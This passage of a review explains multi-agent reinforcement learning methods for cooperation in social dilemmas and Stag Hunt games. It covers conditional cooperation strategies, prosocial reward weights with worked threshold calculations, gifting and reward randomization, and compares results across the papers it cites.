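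Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to combine both signals. In the risky version of Pong, for example, an agent could count its partner's goals instead of waiting for a loss. In Fishery, it would have to judge its partner by the fish that arrive. They did not build such an agent, and how much weight to give each signal when the two disagree remains an open question.

### The need to train beforehand

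CCC and amTFT both require the designer to train policies in the game before the agent meets its partner. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020), a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that many agents will keep learning after deployment. A partner may then look uncooperative only because it hasn't learned to cooperate yet. An agent also has to consider how its own reactions affect what the partner learns.

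Their alternative, learning tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy during the game. After each episode, the agent runs a statistical test of whether its partner's actions fit those of an agent that is also learning to maximise the sum of rewards. If they don't, the agent spends the next episode minimising the partner's reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, two such agents learned to cooperate. A learning tit-for-tat agent also ended up cooperating with an exploiter that knew the test and defected only when it expected to pass.

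The method is less secure in shorter games. Clifton and Riché let one designer choose how strict the test should be, while the other chose between an honest agent and an exploiter. The agents played 4,000 steps of a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When each designer chose the best reply to the other, the first scored −1.23 and the second −1.08. The method also requires each agent to see the other's rewards, which CCC needs only during training.

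In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) raise further objections to CCC and amTFT. Both methods are for two players and switch only between full cooperation and full defection. In a larger group, the best joint plan may also require different players to do different jobs. Eccles and colleagues instead trained "imitators", which get extra reward for matching how much another agent's behaviour helps or harms others. In two games about shared resources, groups of four imitators and one selfish learner achieved better results than groups of five selfish learners.

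In Coins, the imitators did better than selfish agents but did not match amTFT's nearly perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT switches between two very different policies, which makes it easier for a learning partner to notice that defection has consequences. Training beforehand therefore helps by giving the agent a clear threat from the start.

### Learning to adapt to many partners

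Two papers from 2026 remove some of these requirements in different ways. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses no built-in rule for conditional cooperation. Its agents are neural networks that read the whole history of the current game before each move, so they can change their behaviour during a game without further training.

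The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In half of their training games, the partner was another learning agent. In the other half, it was a simple program with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. Across 10 training runs, the agents learned to cooperate with each other, both with a standard learning algorithm and with a new one that plans by simulating the next 15 rounds.

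Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways to see what had caused this. The agents learned to defect when the researchers removed the random programs, and also when they kept the programs but told each agent what kind of partner it faced. To learn to cooperate, the agents apparently had to practise working out who they were playing with.

The explanation that Weis and colleagues propose has three steps, and they tested each one separately:

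- An agent that meets many different partners learns to find the best reply to each of them during the game.
- Another learner can take advantage of this by making cooperation the best reply while keeping more than its fair share of the points. Against a frozen adaptive agent, new agents did learn to extort it in this way.
- When two extorting agents train against each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

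The last step was less reliable with the standard algorithm, where some of the five runs later fell back into mutual defection.

This approach doesn't need a hand-written switching rule, two separate policies or the partner's rewards, but it still requires training beforehand. The planning version first learned from 200,000 games between random programs, then played 20,000 games in each of 30 training phases. The tests covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent sees its partner's move after every round, so they don't show whether the method would work in a game like Fishery.

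### Estimating the partner's interests from one's own

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* also switches between two policies, but the agent learns both while it plays. The agent learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*, *b*), which estimates its own future reward in state *s* if it chooses action *a* and its partner chooses *b*. It also learns to predict the partner's reply *b̂* to each action *a* it could take. It then swaps the two roles and uses *Q*(*s*, *b̂*, *a*) to estimate the partner's future reward.

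The cooperative policy maximises the agent's own value plus a multiple of this estimate, while the defecting policy subtracts a multiple instead. The agent keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it expects from a cooperator. When the total exceeds a limit, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again.

The researchers paired this agent with a selfish learner trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the pair a combined 6 points per round and mutual defection gives it 2. Two PPO learners ended up with 2. A PPO learner and a switching agent reached 5.99, even when the switching agent had no training beforehand. When the agent lacked the switching rule, the PPO learner exploited it and earned 3.7 points per round to the agent's 0.7.

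The results were weaker in a game where two players each name a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 points less. The best total is 20. Two PPO learners averaged 14. A PPO learner paired with a switching agent averaged 16.8 if the agent learned during play and 19.3 if it had trained beforehand. This method no longer requires advance training, but such training can still help.

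Switching didn't help in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid game where players earn points by picking apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. Cleaning earns no points. Two PPO learners earned 14 points in total, a PPO learner and a switching agent earned 16, and a PPO learner and an agent that always cooperated earned 18. The results varied a lot across the five runs, so the order is uncertain. The researchers suggest that punishment is less useful here because the players mainly need to divide the work.

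Reciprocal Q-augmentation thus does not need the partner's rewards or training beforehand, both of which CCC and amTFT require. But the agent has to see the full state of the game and its partner's actions, which a CCC agent does not have to see. Swapping roles also works only if both players have the same possible actions and the game follows the same logic for each, although their payoffs may differ. The method produced nearly full cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the two players had different payoffs, but both players used it in that test.

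## Giving an agent a stake in its partner's reward

CCC and amTFT protect a cooperator from a partner who gains by cheating. In a Stag Hunt, the obstacle is instead doubt about whether the partner will cooperate. For these games, Peysakhovich and Lerer propose a simpler change than a switching rule. They leave the learning algorithm unchanged and include the partner's reward in what the agent maximises.

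### The belief at which an agent starts to hunt

A generalized Stag Hunt has four payoffs. Each player gets *h* if both hunt and *m* if both forage. If only one of them hunts, the hunter gets *g* and the forager gets *c*. The payoffs must satisfy

*h* > *c* ≥ *m* > *g*.

The condition *c* ≥ *m* means that only the hunter suffers if the players fail to coordinate.

A prosocial agent maximises

*U* = (1 − *w*) × own reward + *w* × partner's reward,

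where *w* is the prosociality weight. An agent with *w* = 0 is selfish, one with *w* = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with *w* = 1 cares only about its partner's.

Suppose the agent believes that its partner will hunt with probability *p*. Its expected utility from hunting is

*ph* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *w*)*g* + *wc*],

and its expected utility from foraging is

*p*[(1 − *w*)*c* + *wg*] + (1 − *p*)*m*.

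Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the belief above which the agent hunts:

*p*\* = [(*m* − *g*) − *w*(*c* − *g*)] / (*h* + *m* − *g* − *c*).

Since *c* is larger than *g*, raising *w* always lowers *p*\*. Take *h* = 2, *m* = *c* = 1 and *g* = −4:

| Outcome | Agent's reward | Partner's reward | Utility at *w* = 0 | Utility at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
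| Only the agent hunts | −4 | 1 | −4 | −1.5 |
| Only the partner hunts | 1 | −4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Both forage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A selfish agent hunts only if *p* is above 5/6 (about 0.83). At *w* = 0.5, the threshold falls to 2.5/6 (about 0.42). Hunting alone is then less bad because the agent shares the reward its partner gets from foraging, and foraging is no longer safe because the agent shares the loss if its partner hunts alone.

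The threshold reaches zero at *w* = (*m* − *g*)/(*c* − *g*). At or above this weight, hunting is weakly dominant, meaning it is no worse than foraging whatever the partner does. In the example *m* equals *c*, so this happens only at *w* = 1, when the agent ignores its own reward. If foraging gave a higher reward when the partner hunts than when the partner forages, a smaller weight would be enough. With *h* = 4, *c* = 3, *m* = 1 and *g* = −5, hunting becomes weakly dominant at *w* = 0.75.

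Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against weights above 0.5, because an agent with a higher weight may give up more reward than its partner gains. At 0.5 or below, it accepts a loss only if the partner gains at least as much. They therefore compared *w* = 0 with *w* = 0.5 in their experiments. In their matrix game, where *m* = *c*, a prosocial agent still prefers to forage if it is sure its partner will forage, so any benefit has to come from a larger basin of attraction, the set of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting.

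### How one agent can draw the other along

Under the theorem in the Stag Hunt paper, this basin grows with either player's prosociality. The theorem assumes that each player starts with a belief about what the other will do, chooses the best action given that belief, and then adjusts the belief towards what the other did. If both beliefs are above the players' thresholds, both hunt and each becomes more confident that the other will hunt again. If both are below, both forage and that confidence falls.

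With one prosocial player, the two thresholds differ. Suppose both players in the example start with a belief of 0.75, and each belief moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after the partner hunts and towards 0 after it forages. Two selfish players would forage from the start. If one player has *w* = 0.5, it hunts alone for four rounds while its belief falls to 0.49. By then its selfish partner's belief has risen to 0.84, so the partner starts to hunt too, and both keep hunting.

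If both agents' beliefs start at 0.6, the attempt fails. The prosocial agent's belief falls below 0.42 after four rounds, when its partner's has reached only 0.74, and both agents forage from then on. The outcome depends on whether the selfish agent gains confidence before the prosocial one loses it, and therefore on how fast each learns.

The theorem also shows that if either player's weight is high enough, joint hunting becomes the only stable outcome the players can reach from uncertain beliefs. The same holds for symmetric games with more than two strategies, as long as every pair of strategies forms a generalized Stag Hunt. In such games both players prefer the same equilibrium, so a partner that follows the prosocial agent also benefits.

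### The matrix game and larger groups

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy-gradient agents on the matrix game with *h* = 2 and *m* = *c* = 1, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. Selfish pairs did poorly when this payoff was low. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both so, although some pairs still ended up foraging.

Later results show how rarely selfish learners find joint hunting by themselves. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper limit on how often pairs of selfish policy-gradient learners reach joint hunting when their initial probabilities of hunting are uniformly random. With *g* = −4 in the game above, the limit is 31 per cent of pairs. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, trained 1,024 selfish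 pairs with deep Q-learning at each of three risk levels. Joint hunting emerged in about a quarter of runs at *g* = −2 and in none at *g* = −10.

In larger groups, the effect of one prosocial agent depends on who plays with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose a single action for its games with all its neighbours. On a star network, where four outer agents play only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. On a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

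The thresholds help explain the difference. At *g* = −4, a selfish agent has to expect more than 83 per cent of its neighbours to hunt before it will hunt too. An outer agent on the star has only one neighbour, so it will hunt if the central agent reliably does. On the fully connected network each agent has four neighbours, and three hunters among them make up 75 per cent, which is below the threshold.

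Prosocial rewards did little in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and player *i* receives

*A* × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort).

If *A* is greater than 1, the best outcome is for everyone to choose 5, but it is an equilibrium for all five players to choose any same effort level. Peysakhovich and Lerer gave prosocial players a reward that combined their own with the group's average. Groups of five prosocial players still coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium, even when *A* was high.

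A rough calculation suggests why. Extra effort helps only if the other four players are already at the higher level. If they choose at random, the chance that all four put in at least 1 is 48 per cent, the chance that all four put in at least 2 is 20 per cent, and the chance that all four put in 5 is 1 in 1,296. A player that weighs the group's average reward equally with its own loses 0.6 for each unit of effort, by that weighting, instead of 1. With *A* = 2, it needs a 30 per cent chance that extra effort will matter to make the effort worthwhile, while a selfish player needs 50 per cent. The first unit of effort meets the 30 per cent threshold, but the second does not.

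### Hunting, waiting and keeping a streak going

The researchers then turned to four games in which hunting and foraging are whole policies. The first three take place on a 5 × 5 grid:

- **Markov Stag Hunt:** a plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it. A stag gives 5 points to each agent if both step on it together, but an agent that meets it alone loses points. The stag always moves towards the nearest agent.
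- **Harvest:** a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it. A mature plant gives 2 points to both agents, whichever of them picks it.
- **Escalation:** both agents earn 1 point each time they step together onto a marked square, and a neighbouring square then lights up. If one agent leaves the path, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak, and the game ends.
- **Escalation Pong:** both players earn 1 point whenever either hits the ball. If one misses, the other pays a penalty proportional to the number of hits so far.

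Both agents started from random policies and learned by playing each other. Peysakhovich and Lerer measured only the points their own agent earned. A prosocial agent that does better on this measure is a good choice even for a designer who doesn't care about the partner.

Prosocial rewards helped in all four games, and higher risk reduced coordination. In the two Escalation games, the agents' scores changed smoothly with the risk and with the number of prosocial agents, because a pair can settle on a streak of any length. In Harvest and Markov Stag Hunt, a pair ended up either always or never taking the risk. One prosocial agent was often enough in Harvest, but in Markov Stag Hunt it made little difference unless its partner was prosocial too.

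Harvest is easier because agents that move at random sometimes pick mature plants and discover that they are worth more. An agent with *w* = 0.5 also risks little by waiting, since a young plant is worth half a point to it whichever player picks it, while a mature one is worth 2 points. Once one agent waits, more plants survive to maturity, and its partner can easily learn to wait as well.

In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag follows the nearest agent, so an untrained agent usually meets it alone. Two agents catch it by chance only if the other one wanders onto the same square at the same moment. A single prosocial agent therefore learns to stay away before it has seen much benefit from hunting. If both are prosocial, each also has a reason to approach the stag, to spare its partner from meeting it alone. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it.

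The basin of attraction thus depends both on the payoffs of the two equilibria and on what happens while agents explore. In Harvest, for example, lengthening the young stage does not change either equilibrium payoff, but it means that an agent picking plants at random finds fewer mature ones.

Nesterov-Rappoport (2022) rebuilt the three grid games as open-source software in *The Evolution of Trust*, an undergraduate thesis at Drew University. The experiments varied the risk but used only selfish agents, so they don't test the prosociality weight. In the matrix game, simple learners learned to hunt together in about 15 per cent of low-risk runs and no high-risk runs.

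Deep Q-learning agents on the grid showed the opposite pattern. When the penalty for meeting the stag alone was 1 point instead of 0.5, their scores began to rise halfway through training, and Nesterov-Rappoport infers that they had started to seek out the stag. This is weak evidence that risk can help, since both penalties were small compared with the 5 points for a joint catch, and Nesterov-Rappoport warns that a repeat could turn out differently.

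### When caring about the partner costs too much

An agent with a fixed concern for its partner is easy to exploit in a social dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a weight of *w* = 0.5 removes the temptation to defect, as training on the summed reward does for CCC's cooperative policy. But a CCC agent can switch to defecting, while the fixed-weight agent keeps cooperating even against a defector. It does so because it values being exploited at 2.5 and mutual defection at only 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend conditional cooperation for such games, and note that it could also work in the Stag Hunts they studied.

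A partner that doesn't adapt causes a similar loss even in a true Stag Hunt. Suppose the partner in the example with *g* = −4 hunts 60 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does. This is above the prosocial agent's threshold of 0.42, so the agent keeps hunting and earns −0.4 points per round on average. A selfish agent would forage and earn 1.

Prosocial rewards can also slow learning. If an agent's actions barely affect its partner's reward, adding that reward mostly adds noise, and the agent needs more experience to find out which of its actions were good.

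Outside simulations, an agent may not see its partner's reward. The learners in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* fit a model of their own reward to their own experience and apply it to what they see others do. This recovers the others' rewards if the same event gives everyone the same reward. Otherwise, it estimates only the reward the agent itself would have received in their place. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, inequality-averse learners produced more with these estimates than with the true rewards, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much.

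Even when both agents are prosocial, adding up rewards leaves open who does the unpleasant work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, replace the weighted sum with

*U* = [(1 − *w*) × own return^ρ + *w* × partner's return^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a return is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. At ρ = 1 this has the same form as Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula. Smaller values of ρ penalize inequality. With equal weights and ρ = 0.2, returns of 5 and 5 have a utility of 5, while returns of 10 and 0 have a utility of only 0.31.

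They tested pairs of agents in a version of the river game where half of all cleaning attempts failed. With *w* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, both agents cleaned in 9 of 10 training runs. When each agent received the average of the two rewards, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. The pairs with the fairness term collected 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 with averaged rewards and 0.12 for selfish agents.

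In a game where apples stop growing if agents pick too many, the scores were 0.72, 0.58 and 0.49, though all methods used the same random seed. Wei and colleagues gave both agents the same preferences, so a designer who controls only one agent can't expect these gains.

### Other ways to reach joint hunting

Wang and colleagues object that prosocial rewards require someone who can force agents to care about each other. This is a fair objection to making a whole group prosocial, but Peysakhovich and Lerer mainly propose changing only the designer's own agent.

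Wang and colleagues instead keep all agents selfish and let them give each other part of their reward. A gift always lowers the giver's reward, so agents eventually stop giving, and the game keeps its original equilibria. But early in training, agents give gifts while exploring, and a gift of 10 points can more than make up for a failed hunt.

| Payoff for hunting alone | Joint hunting without gifts | Joint hunting with gifts |
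|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifting helped when the risk was high, but about four in five pairs still foraged. At low risk it did slightly worse than no gifting, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. It can also be used only in games where the designer can add these actions.

Tang and colleagues change the rewards more freely. Their method trains pairs of agents on many versions of a game with randomly altered payoffs, tests the resulting policies in the original game, and trains the best pair further. In the matrix Stag Hunt, the chance of finding joint hunting is at least 1 − 0.6^*N* after *N* random versions, or over 99 per cent after ten.

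In a grid game adapted from Markov Stag Hunt, this method scored higher than six alternatives, including shared rewards. In Escalation, removing the penalty during training was enough to find the best strategy. Concern for the partner is therefore only one useful change to the reward, and sometimes not the best one. But the method requires control over both agents, so it can't replace a single prosocial agent among strangers.

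Selfish agents may also coordinate better if they learn more slowly. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates pairs of agents that repeatedly choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. The stag is worth 4 points to each agent if both choose it and nothing to an agent that chooses it alone, while the hare is always worth 1. The fastest learners ended up hunting the stag together about half the time, and the slowest about 90 per cent of the time. Fast learners also did better if they accidentally chose the other action in 20 to 30 per cent of rounds.

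The first few rounds explain this. A hare always brings a reward, so choosing it makes an agent more likely to choose it again. Hunting the stag brings a reward only if both agents try it at once, which happens a quarter of the time when they choose at random. Fast learners often settle on the hare before they have hunted the stag together, while slow or error-prone ones keep trying both. In a related experiment with 45 pairs of people, who could watch each other move, both partners chose the stag in 56 per cent of rounds and the hare in 27 per cent.

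This game is much less risky than the ones Peysakhovich and Lerer studied. With *h* = 4, *m* = *c* = 1 and *g* = 0, a selfish agent's threshold is only 0.25, so a selfish agent that expected its partner to choose at random would do better by hunting. Slow learning here keeps agents from settling too early on the worse option. The simulations don't show whether it would also help when hunting alone brings a large loss, which is the case that prosocial rewards address.
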